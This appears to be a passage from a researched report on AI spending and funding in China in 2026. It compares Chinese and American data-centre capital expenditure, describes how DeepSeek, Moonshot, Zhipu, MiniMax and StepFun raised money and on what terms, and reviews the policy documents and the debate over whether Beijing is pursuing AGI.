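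The 2.6 billion is so low because Tencent had paid in advance for compute. Without those prepayments, free cash flow would have been positive 16.9 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026), so the prepayments must have been about 86 billion. Tencent recorded them under operating cash flow, so it was probably renting the compute. It therefore paid out around 151 billion yuan in three months, 65.1 billion for capital expenditure and 86.0 billion for compute, which is nearly twice the headline figure. Some of that will pay for computing in later quarters. Tencent went from net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June to net debt of 13.7 billion at the end of September, according to HK01's *騰訊Q3經調整跌6% AI累自由現金流轉負691億 資本開支季飆54%*.

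ByteDance planned to pay for much of its 2026 spending out of the roughly $50 billion (350 billion yuan) of profit it made in 2025. In the first half of 2026, profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion (140 billion yuan), even though revenue rose by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. In September, banks were preparing to lend it $29.6 billion (207 billion yuan), according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). If profit stays level in the second half, the year's profit and the loan would total about 487 billion yuan. ByteDance could therefore afford its planned 400 to 500 billion yuan of spending, but only by borrowing on this scale or drawing heavily on savings. China's biggest banks are state-owned, so any share they take of such loans is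 state credit, which most counts of state support for AI leave out.

### The American figures

China's spending is usually compared with that of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, the four largest American builders of data centres. These companies spent $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). Early in 2026 they had announced AI spending of $650 billion (4.55 trillion yuan) for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). By late April their plans added up to as much as $725 billion, and by November the Financial Times put the likely total at about $740 billion (5.18 trillion yuan), according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

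From July to September 2026, the four American companies spent $207 billion (1.45 trillion yuan), 11 times as much as Tencent and Alibaba combined. Part of that gap is because the comparison is between four companies and two. On average, each American company spent about five and a half times as much as each Chinese company.

The Chinese and American companies differ less in financial strain than in the amounts they spend. Tencent and Google each put roughly 40% of the quarter's revenue into AI infrastructure, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* (2026). Alibaba's share was about 19%, although low-margin grocery and delivery sales raise its revenue and so lower that share. Amazon, Google and Meta together had negative free cash flow of $45.2 billion in the quarter. Over the first nine months of 2026, the four American companies spent $496.7 billion on fixed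 assets and generated $498 billion in operating cash flow, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). The American companies can spend more mainly because their existing businesses earn more.

### Why published totals disagree

Company spending plans and state fund commitments describe money that has not yet been paid. ByteDance's plan for 2026 tripled between December and May, before the company could have spent most of the money. Even for a finished quarter, the amount booked can differ from the amount paid. Tencent booked 81.4 billion yuan of capital expenditure in one quarter and paid 65.1 billion. Estimates of American spending also vary. After the same day's earnings reports in April, the Wall Street Journal put the 2026 total at more than $670 billion and Bloomberg put it at as much as $725 billion, probably because they added up different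 ends of the companies' forecasts.

Double counting affects totals of company spending as well as totals of state funds. Suppose Alibaba invests 1 billion yuan in a model start-up, the start-up spends it on renting Alibaba's computers, and Alibaba buys 1 billion yuan of chips to meet that demand. Adding venture investment to capital expenditure gives 2 billion yuan, although only 1 billion yuan of chips were bought. The overlap could be large, since AI laboratories are among the customers driving Alibaba's cloud growth.

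People also confuse money for chips with money for models. Big Fund III has 284 billion yuan for chips and chip-making equipment, apart from its stake in the national AI fund. An estimate of state support for AI that includes all of Big Fund III is almost six times as large as one that counts only the national AI fund. Chip factories matter to language models in the long run, but none of that 284 billion yuan pays for a training run this year.

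Databases of private investment have the opposite flaw, because they count only purchases of shares in young companies. They miss the largest item, the internet companies' own capital expenditure, along with bank loans, local subsidies and much state finance. They also miss American capital expenditure, so a comparison based on them measures only how much start-ups in each country raise. Public spending is the hardest part to check from abroad. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control of AI, notes that English-language evidence covers Chinese finance unevenly.

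Money spent on data centres goes further in China because buildings, labour and power equipment are cheaper there. As an illustration, if these make up 40% of the cost of a data centre and cost half as much as in America, the same capacity costs 20% less, and a yuan of spending goes 1.25 times as far. This suggests a modest upward correction to the Chinese figures. A purchasing-power conversion, which compares what money buys at home, would roughly double them. That is far too much for data centres, because chips sell on a world market and ByteDance planned to spend more than half of its first 2026 budget on them. Ke Yan, an analyst at DZT Research, told Bloomberg that local costs make the gap narrower than it appears from the headline figures.

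Alibaba attributes part of its 75% increase in spending from April to June to more expensive chip components, so its computing capacity must have grown by less than its spending. American companies face the same price increases, so the increases affect comparisons between years more than comparisons between countries.

Some Chinese spending happens outside China. ByteDance has a $25 billion (175 billion yuan) project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. The Thai project alone is worth about as much as the company's capital expenditure in 2025, though ByteDance will presumably spread the cost over several years. These sums count towards what Chinese companies spend, but not towards what gets built in China. The overseas sites also serve TikTok's users, so part of their capacity probably has little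 to do with language models.

Exchange rates make a smaller difference. Alibaba (2026) converts its third-quarter revenue at about 6.70 yuan to the dollar, while City News Service converts the same revenue at about 7.13, so their dollar figures differ by 6%.

### A range for 2026

The ranges below cover the four internet companies' total capital expenditure, at home and abroad, on AI and everything else. The American figures also include warehouses and offices, so the two sets of figures are roughly comparable.

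| Billion yuan | 2025 | January–September 2026 | Likely total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 79 | 166 | 210–250 |
| Alibaba | 126 (year to March 2026) | about 146 | 195–215 |
| ByteDance | 150–175 | not published | 200–500 |
| Baidu | about 14 | not known | 10–20 |
| Four Chinese companies | about 370–395 | | about 615–985 |
| Four American companies | 2,870 | 3,477 | about 5,180 |

Tencent's lower figure assumes that spending in the last quarter falls back to the average of the first two, and its upper figure assumes that it matches the third. Alibaba spent about 56 billion yuan from October 2025 to March 2026, which is its 126 billion total minus the 38.7 billion and 31.5 billion it spent in the previous two quarters. The table includes half of that for January to March, plus between 50 and 68 billion for the last quarter. ByteDance's range runs from its early May budget to the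 top of its later plan. Baidu's 2025 figure is four times its third-quarter spending, and its 2026 range is a guess around that number, which is too small to matter.

On these figures, the American companies are spending between five and nine times as much as the Chinese ones in 2026, compared with a little over seven times as much in 2025. Correcting for cheaper construction in China at the illustrative rate above lowers the 2026 range to between four and seven times. Whether China is catching up depends mostly on ByteDance. If it spends 200 billion yuan, the ratio will have risen since 2025, and if it spends 500 billion, the ratio will have fallen considerably. The September loan makes a figure well above 200 billion more likely.

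Companies other than the four on each side are also investing. SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion (617 billion yuan) in 2026, about as much as the lower estimate for the four Chinese companies together, though some of SpaceX's investment is for rockets and satellites. China's state-owned phone companies and Huawei also build data centres. Worldwide totals depend just as much on what is counted. JPMorgan forecasts that AI-related capital expenditure will nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, which implies a little over $700 billion for 2026. The four American companies spend about that much by themselves, so the bank presumably leaves out their spending unrelated to AI.

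A total for China should also include outside investment in AI companies. Yicai Global counted more than 300 billion yuan of this across all of Chinese AI in the first half of 2026. Doubling that for the full year gives 600 billion, and adding the four internet companies' spending gives 1.2 to 1.6 trillion yuan ($170–230 billion). This total double-counts what start-ups pay the internet companies for compute, and it leaves out what phone companies, Huawei and local governments spend on their own data centres.

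The state's share of that total is uncertain, but it can be bounded. The low estimate counts only publicly traceable sums, such as the 5.4 billion yuan from the national AI fund and the roughly 21 billion that state capital supplied to DeepSeek's November round, which together make up about 2% of the total. The high estimate assumes that state-linked investors supplied half of all outside investment, well above their share of that DeepSeek round. That would be 300 billion yuan, or about a quarter of the total if the internet companies spend at the bottom of their range. Removing the overlap between start-up funding and capital expenditure would raise that share somewhat, but the internet companies' own money would still pay for about half of the total or more.

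## How did the start-ups raise their money, and on what terms?

The start-ups have no shopping or games business to pay for their chips, so they sell shares. In 2023 and 2024 the main buyers were internet companies. By 2026 the start-ups were also selling to the public in Hong Kong and to phone companies, car makers and brokers that wanted a stake in a famous model developer. The terms depended on how badly a start-up needed the money. Moonshot sold more than a third of its shares to Alibaba within a year of starting, while DeepSeek raised over 150 billion yuan and its founder kept nearly all the votes.

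### Alibaba and Tencent as shareholders

In mid-2023 Tencent joined a MiniMax round of about $250 million (1.75 billion yuan). That October Zhipu announced that it had raised 2.5 billion yuan during the year from a group that included Alibaba, Ant and Tencent. The largest deals came in early 2024. In February Alibaba led a round of more than $1 billion (7 billion yuan) for Moonshot at a valuation of about $2.5 billion (17.5 billion yuan), and in March it led one of about $600 million (4.2 billion yuan) for MiniMax at a similar valuation. Alibaba later disclosed that it had paid about $800 million (5.6 billion yuan) for roughly 36% of Moonshot. Tencent bought into Moonshot in August 2024, when it was valued at $3.3 billion (23 billion yuan). By the end of 2024, Alibaba or Tencent held shares in every start-up described here except DeepSeek, and 鉅亨網's *中國AI六小龍衝刺上市 智譜AI與MiniMax傳通過港交所聆訊* (2025)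 lists both among MiniMax's backers.

Cloud companies have a particular reason to invest in model developers, which spend much of their money on compute. If a developer rents that compute from its shareholder, part of the investment comes back as revenue. Press reports at the time described some of Alibaba's payment to Moonshot as credit for Alibaba's cloud services. Suppose Alibaba gives a start-up 100 million yuan of cloud credit in exchange for shares, and supplying the compute costs Alibaba 60 million. Alibaba gets 100 million yuan of shares for 60 million, along with a cloud customer that would find it troublesome to leave. The start-up gets access to chips it would have struggled to buy.

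Alibaba's investments were also a hedge. In 2023 nobody knew whether its own Qwen models would succeed, and stakes in five rivals cost little compared with its other spending. Tencent's reasons had more to do with products. It has since agreed with StepFun to combine its video, maps and payment services with StepFun's models in a voice assistant for cars, according to 鉅亨網's *階躍星辰衝刺港股「大模型第三股」* (2026). The drawback for the start-ups was that their largest shareholders were also their competitors.

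### Zhipu and MiniMax on the Hong Kong exchange

Zhipu had completed 16 funding rounds by March 2025, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, a Romanian account of a Reuters report. Zhongguancun Science City, a state-backed Beijing investor, invested in a 3 billion yuan round in December 2024, and Hangzhou's city investment group invested in the next one.

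Early investors in Zhipu and MiniMax needed a way to sell their stakes, and Hong Kong's stock exchange accepted technology companies that were still losing money. Zhipu's shares began trading there on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax's a day later, as Semafor's *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026) reported. Zhipu raised HK$4.17 billion (3.7 billion yuan, at about 0.9 yuan to the Hong Kong dollar) and MiniMax HK$4.60 billion (4.1 billion yuan), according to Caixin figures in Brasil 247's *Chinesa StepFun capta US$ 717 milhões e supera IPOs de rivais*. That same month, StepFun raised more than either company, from private investors.

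The shares then rose to prices that had little to do with revenue. Zhipu had sold its shares at HK$116.20, and in June they reached HK$2,980, as 張 reported in *智譜及MiniMax俱瀉逾4% 半年禁售期將屆滿 投資者率先沽貨*. Very few were for sale, and even after Zhipu issued more in July, only about 13.5% could trade freely, according to *Tencent- und Alibaba-Partner Moonshot entfacht KI-Schock* (2026). When many buyers compete for few shares, the price can rise far above what anyone would pay for the whole company, and a single piece of news can bring it down. Zhipu's shares fell by as much as 26% on 17 July, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

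By early December, MiniMax's shares had fallen to about a tenth of their peak and Zhipu's to about an eighth, although both were usually described as having fallen to a tenth. MiniMax's record close was HK$1,238 on 18 March, according to *MiniMax Aktie mit Kursexplosion* (2026). Prices in am730's *MiniMax推新AI模型 股價曾飆升逾四成半* (2026) imply that it closed at HK$144.23 on 3 December, and Leung's *MiniMax surges 19% on new model buzz, Hong Kong stocks slip* (2026) gives that day's rise as 19.14%. It must therefore have closed at about HK$121 on 2 December, which is 9.8% of the record and well below the listing price of HK$165. The shares jumped again on 4 December, after MiniMax released its M4 model. According to *Z.AI Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-tip site, Zhipu closed at HK$379.20 on 1 December, which was still more than three times its listing price.

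Bloomberg says, in Mint's *China AI Model Stocks’ $150 Billion Drop Shows No Sign of Easing*, that the shares fell because Chinese developers kept cutting prices, American ones followed, and investors expected DeepSeek and Moonshot to compete for their money with listings of their own. Early investors can also sell once their lock-up, a period in which they have agreed to keep their shares, ends. About 178 million Zhipu shares, nearly two-fifths of the company, come out of lock-up in January 2027.

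MiniMax and Zhipu both raised much more after listing than at the listing. The day MiniMax's first lock-up ended in July, it announced a sale of new shares at HK$268 each and of HK$6.5 billion in convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares at HK$335. The two sales brought in about HK$16 billion (14.4 billion yuan), roughly three and a half times the proceeds of its listing, according to 經濟通's *MiniMax*. Buyers of the new shares had lost almost half their money by 3 December, but MiniMax kept the cash it had raised. The bonds are a bigger problem for the company because they fall due in 2027, and holders will want their HK$6.5 billion (5.9 billion yuan) back unless the share price more than doubles from its 3 December level. Zhipu raised about $5 billion (35 billion yuan) in September, also through new shares and convertible bonds, according to *Z.AI Aktie*.

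### Moonshot

Moonshot stayed private, and its valuation rose from $4.3 billion (30 billion yuan) at the end of 2025 to about $50 billion (350 billion yuan) by September 2026. In July it was closing a round at $30 billion (210 billion yuan) and told investors it might list within six months, according to a source cited in *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026). If later rounds have diluted Alibaba's stake from 36% to 20%, which is plausible, it would be worth $10 billion (70 billion yuan), more than 12 times what Alibaba paid.

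Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, roughly the latest month's subscription and usage income multiplied by twelve, also rose. It was $300 million (2.1 billion yuan) in June, according to 經濟通's *異動股｜智譜挫12％MiniMax跌半成，國產大模型同業集體技術大躍進*. Bloomberg's sources later put it at $1 billion (7 billion yuan) and expected $2 billion by December, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Investors therefore valued the company at about 100 times recurring revenue in July and about 50 times in the last round, because revenue grew faster than the valuation. Annual recurring revenue makes a company look stronger than it is when customers can switch to a cheaper model within days, and the price war that hurt Zhipu and MiniMax gave them a reason to switch.

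Moonshot has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in the first quarter of 2027 and is considering raising up to $5 billion (35 billion yuan). The full amount would be about four and a half times what Zhipu and MiniMax together raised at their listings. A data-security investigation by Chinese regulators could change the listing date and the valuation.

### StepFun

StepFun relied more on state-linked and industrial investors. It raised more than 5 billion yuan in January 2026 and nearly $2.5 billion (17.5 billion yuan) in May. The May investors included the phone manufacturers Huaqin and Longcheer, the telecoms company ZTE, and the Hong Kong government's investment company, according to 凤凰网's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). Tencent invested for the third time. Investors were proposing a valuation of up to $12 billion (84 billion yuan), about 70 times the 1.2 billion yuan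 of revenue StepFun expected for the year.

StepFun also had the backing of Shanghai's main state investor, which signed a cooperation agreement with it in October 2024 and later became a shareholder. On 24 November 2026 the Communist Party's anti-corruption body announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the city's party chief, who had promoted its AI companies. StepFun suspended its Hong Kong listing shortly afterwards, according to two people quoted by Reuters in Business Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall*. Because of the case, StepFun's private investors now have to wait to sell their shares. The securities regulator is reviewing technology investments linked to Chen. Reuters has not established wrongdoing by any of the companies, and some delays may ease once Shanghai has a new party chief.

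### DeepSeek's first round

High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek until 2026, and Liang Wenfeng turned outside investors away. Then DeepSeek needed more compute, and rivals such as ByteDance and Xiaomi were hiring its researchers. Share options do little to keep researchers if nobody knows what the shares are worth, and selling shares to outsiders sets a price. ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) argues that the departures, not a shortage of compute, forced the sale. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, gives both reasons, and DeepSeek's heavier spending on data centres since then supports that account.

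In April there was talk of DeepSeek raising at least $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion (70 billion yuan), according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). By mid-June the valuation was 350 billion yuan, five times as high. Besides the large sums from Liang, Tencent and CATL, ciw.news lists about 3 billion yuan each from the online retailer JD.com, the games company NetEase and the venture firm IDG Capital.

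Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent, according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The terms protected that aim by limiting investors' control. Investors in Liang's partnership share in any gains, but Liang, as its manager, casts the votes. They also agreed not to sell for five years. The national AI fund is the one exception, with votes and no lock-up.

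The Information reported these terms, but Reuters could not verify them at the time, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Company records have since confirmed that outsiders in the second round invested through a partnership Liang controls. The evidence for the five-year lock-up, which reportedly ends early if DeepSeek goes public, still comes from The Information's reporting.

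The evidence for the price is stronger. Besides the filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, AsiaOne describes one by Jiuan Medical, whose subsidiary paid 750 million yuan for about 0.21% of DeepSeek. That implies a value of roughly 357 billion yuan for the company. Neither filing specifies whether the investors received new or existing shares, so each shows the price of one transaction, which may not be the price for the whole round.

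### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in July, at a valuation of 500 billion yuan before the new investment. It first sought 50 billion yuan, then 80 billion, and finished with 105.5 billion at the end of October. The amount grew partly because chips became more expensive. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a summary of The Information's report. The full 105.5 billion would buy servers with about 44,000 of these chips at the new price, compared with 56,000 at the old one. DeepSeek also wanted reserves in case investors lost faith in AI.

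DeepSeek has not announced how much it raised, but company registry data can be used to check the reported figures. The registry lists Tencent with 9.5653% of the second-round partnership and China Mobile with 7.6522%, according to IT之家. The Information puts their contributions at 10 billion and 8 billion yuan, and both imply a partnership total of 104.5 billion yuan. The 1 billion yuan missing from that total matches what the national AI fund reportedly invested, again outside the partnership. With that investment, the fund owns about 0.39% of DeepSeek, compared with the 0.23% it would own otherwise.

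According to the registry, the new shares make up 17.43% of DeepSeek, so a price of 105.5 billion implies a valuation of about 605 billion for the whole company. That equals its 500 billion value before the investment plus the new money. Most reports give 615.5 billion, and 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* gives 607.8 billion, so the figures differ by less than 2%.

### The founder's control and the planned listing

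Before outsiders invested, Liang owned 84.29% of DeepSeek and controlled all the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. After the second round he owned about 67.42%, by IT之家's calculation. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major changes such as a merger or a capital increase, so his own shares are just enough to approve them.

Liang also votes the partnerships' shares. The second-round partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, and Liang owns 99% of the consultancy that is its managing partner. If the national AI fund is the only outsider with votes, Liang controls about 99.6% of the votes. 世界新聞網 reports that investors had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information. More investors wanted to join than DeepSeek would accept.

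A listing would loosen some of this. DeepSeek has hired the broker CITIC Securities to prepare one on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, and aims to start the process in 2026, according to Business Standard's *China's DeepSeek taps CITIC Securities for domestic IPO* (2026). In September CITIC was examining DeepSeek's books, but the two had not signed the formal agreement that precedes an application, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026). Trading could begin in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026), which notes that companies in strategic industries usually list on the mainland first. A Hong Kong listing would give DeepSeek's shares more foreign buyers. A prospectus would publish DeepSeek's accounts and the rights of each class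 of shareholder.

### What state-linked investors get

State-linked investors now own stakes in all five start-ups. The values below are the latest available, and the sums raised by Moonshot and Zhipu are minimums.

| Start-up | Raised in 2026, billion yuan | Value, billion yuan | State-linked investors | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 156.5, including 20 from Liang | 605–616 (November) | National AI fund, China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities and others | Shanghai, in preparation |
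| Moonshot | 24.5 | 350 (September) | National AI fund | Hong Kong, planned for early 2027 |
| Zhipu | 39 | about 160 (1 December) | Funds from Beijing, Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| MiniMax | 18.5 | about 45 (3 December) | China Life's investment arm, a Shanghai district fund | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| StepFun | more than 20 | up to 84 (June) | Shanghai's main state investor, Hong Kong's investment company | Hong Kong, suspended |

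State-linked investors supplied 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first round and 27% in its second, or about 28.5 billion of 105.5 billion yuan, according to Chinese media summaries of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. China Mobile and CITIC Securities invested 8 billion yuan each, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life supplied most of the rest of the state-linked money. The state-linked share of the second round falls to 19% if CITIC Securities is not counted. It is a listed broker whose main shareholder is a state-owned group, and it will earn fees from DeepSeek's listing.

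Over both rounds, technology companies supplied 41.9% of the money, venture and private equity firms 26.5%, state-linked investors 18.8% and Liang 12.8%. The state-linked investors' share of the company is much smaller than their share of the money, because investors paid a high price for a small part of the company. At a valuation of 605 billion yuan, their 28.5 billion yuan buys 4.7%. The national AI fund's first purchase brings the state-linked stake to about 5%, of which only the fund's 0.39% is known to carry votes.

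The ciw.news headline, that DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote, fits the reported terms but overstates how useful the vote is. A holder of 0.39% cannot block or pass anything while Liang holds two-thirds. However, Chinese company law lets even the smallest direct shareholder in a company like DeepSeek read its financial reports and board resolutions and ask to inspect its accounts. China Mobile, which invested much more, has no such right as a limited partner because its stake is in the partnership.

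The phone companies have commercial reasons to accept that. They rent out computing power and sell AI services to businesses and local governments, and 世界新聞網 reports that most industrial investors in the round mainly wanted to work with DeepSeek later. All the state-linked investors also stand to profit if the listing succeeds. None of them is known to have gained a say over what DeepSeek researches, whether it publishes its models, or how much it spends on making them safe.

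## What does the Chinese government want from language models?

State investors have bought small stakes in China's model developers but have no known say over the companies' research, so the government's aims are clearer from its policy documents. Officials mainly want AI that factories, hospitals and government offices can use, that runs on Chinese chips and stays under Communist Party control. Some documents also mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, but analysts disagree about whether Beijing is racing to build it.

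### How much weight the documents carry

In China the Party sets the direction and the state carries it out. The Party's Central Committee approved its priorities for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025. The national legislature turns such priorities into a more detailed outline, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The legislature approved the plan on 12 March 2026. The plan covers economic and science policy up to 2030, and ministries shape their own policies to fit it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

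The State Council issues "opinions", which are instructions despite the name. It addressed the AI Plus opinions of August 2025 to every province and ministry, and told the NDRC to coordinate the work. Ministries then write their own plans. The education ministry cited the opinions as one of two grounds for its 2026 plan to bring AI into schools. The plan is available in English as CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026).

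The Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership, holds a study session roughly every six weeks. An expert lectures, Xi Jinping speaks, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. Officials and companies learn what Xi prefers from these summaries. The April 2025 session was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018.

These papers show what leaders want officials to work on, but they rarely contain budgets. In *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists from Stanford University's DigiChina, Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, says the new plan has many aspirations but few specifics.

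### Where AGI appears in the texts

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) called for China to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Companies were to choose the technology, while the government planned, supported and regulated.

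The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) argues that AGI was already a research target in 2017. Its evidence includes a phrase it translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory", which DigiChina translates as "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The phrase comes at the end of the first of eight items on a list of basic research, which also includes quantum computing and machines modelled on the brain. Jamestown also cites the goal of AI with "strong generalization", but in machine learning that usually means coping with examples that were not in the training data. Better evidence is the State Council's hope for combined human and machine systems whose learning would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", though this was one of dozens of ambitions.

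Much of the disagreement comes from one Chinese term, 通用人工智能. It can mean AGI in the American sense, or "general-purpose AI", as opposed to a program that only recognises faces or plays Go. The Politburo first used it in April 2023, when it said China should attach importance to developing general AI and preventing risks, as Heide reports in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. The state-run Economic Daily then defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", which leaves room for both meanings. A later article in the Party's People's Daily contrasted it with specialised AI and said it was still at an early stage, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

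Beijing's city government used the term "AGI" even more broadly. The English text of Beijing Municipality (2023) lists 21 measures to promote AGI, six of which would apply "AGI technologies" to work such as answering residents' enquiries, assisting doctors and serving bank customers. No machine in 2023 matched people at most cognitive tasks, so the term must have included ordinary language models. Only the eleventh measure concerns new paths to AGI, through general-purpose agents, AI in robots and brain-inspired systems. Most of the others deal with computing power, data, supervision and tools for building large models.

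MIIT also listed general AI as a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk, the projects the ministry described aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025. Even with Nvidia's H100 chips, a data centre of that size would take more than nine months to train one of the leading models of 2023.

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China had to "win superiority" in AI, master high-end chips and basic software, and direct the technology strongly towards applications. He also warned of "unprecedented risks", according to Xinhua's summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Helen Toner of CSET points out in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that the summary does not mention AGI, or even language models, and that the lecturer was a specialist in computer vision. The two-page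 summary cannot cover everything the leaders discussed, but it shows what they chose to tell officials three months after DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines around the world.

AGI is also absent from the AI Plus opinions, but the 15th Five-Year Plan mentions it in half a sentence of a paragraph on algorithms. After listing agents, robots and other technologies to encourage, the government promises to be "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in the same DigiChina forum as Murphy, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, though many of them concern AI Plus, which has its own box.

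Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, notes in the DigiChina forum that the government left AGI out of its one-year work report for 2026. She infers that officials think AGI is worth pursuing over several years but is not urgent.

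### What the 70% target measures

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) sets the best-known numerical targets in Chinese AI policy. It calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart devices include cars, phones, computers, robots, home appliances and wearables, so the 2027 target does not mean that 70% of companies, workers or economic output will depend on AI.

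The United States Studies Centre in Sydney notes that the State Council has not explained how to calculate the rate, and the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose 70% of the phones sold in a year can run AI, nobody bought such a phone before that year, and people keep a phone for four years. AI phones would then make up 70% of sales but only about 18% of the phones in use. A city could also reach a high rate through ordinary phone upgrades without any change in how its factories work.

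In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a MERICS commentary, Arcesati sees the percentages as signals to Party officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. She would rather judge the policy by output per worker in each industry, which would be harder to inflate but would take years to show an effect.

Most of the State Council's opinions deal with adopting AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. The council also wants better models, and asks for new architectures, cheaper training methods, breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, and long-term state capital for AI.

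### The dispute over AGI

In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, September 2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of the government's influential advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and nothing suggests a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. The leaders want AI to move the economy away from cheap exports. On this view, the real race is between American companies that use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

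Kyle Chan at Brookings reached a similar conclusion. He thinks Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into cars, phones and robots. He attributes this partly to government policy and partly to American export controls on advanced chips. The export controls make it harder to tell how much is due to policy, because a developer that concentrates on efficiency for lack of chips might behave like an American one if it could buy more.

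Jamestown replies that frontier research and adoption are two parts of one strategy, in which widespread use brings economic growth and support for the Party, and breakthroughs give China control of the technology. Its strongest evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two national ministries have backed since 2020. The institute's task is to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is close to what Americans mean by AGI. Anhui province has a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme covering five branches of it, from robotics to brain-inspired systems.

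The texts support Jamestown's point that Xi and the State Council both ask for research and adoption together. Jamestown also argues that the State Council made "applied AGI" a national benchmark by setting targets for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, such as booking a trip. But the targets count agents together with smart devices, so China could meet them without anything close to AGI. Some local schemes also look more like business promotion. For example, a national general AI contest in Anhui in 2023 drew more than 300 teams and offered subsidies to winners who set up in the province.

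In September 2026 a reply in The Wire China called it a misconception that Beijing's interest in deployment means China is not serious about AGI. It cited two strong new models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2. These show that Chinese laboratories work at or near the frontier, which some accounts of China's practical approach had played down. They are weaker evidence of what the government wants, because both companies were trying to build the best model they could before any state fund is known to have bought their shares.

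The two sides also use "racing to AGI" in different senses. It can mean wanting the most capable models, which Beijing clearly does. It can also mean believing that AGI is only a few years away and will give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, so the country should concentrate its resources on it. In early 2025 ChinaTalk presented the argument as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. It judged the sceptic stronger, particularly on government policy, because it found no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. That was before the five-year plan and before the national AI fund invested in DeepSeek and Moonshot.

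The claim that Beijing hides its real aims to avoid alarming Washington is a poor explanation for AI Plus, because thousands of local officials have to know what a policy is before they can carry it out. The claim could be true of a secret military programme.

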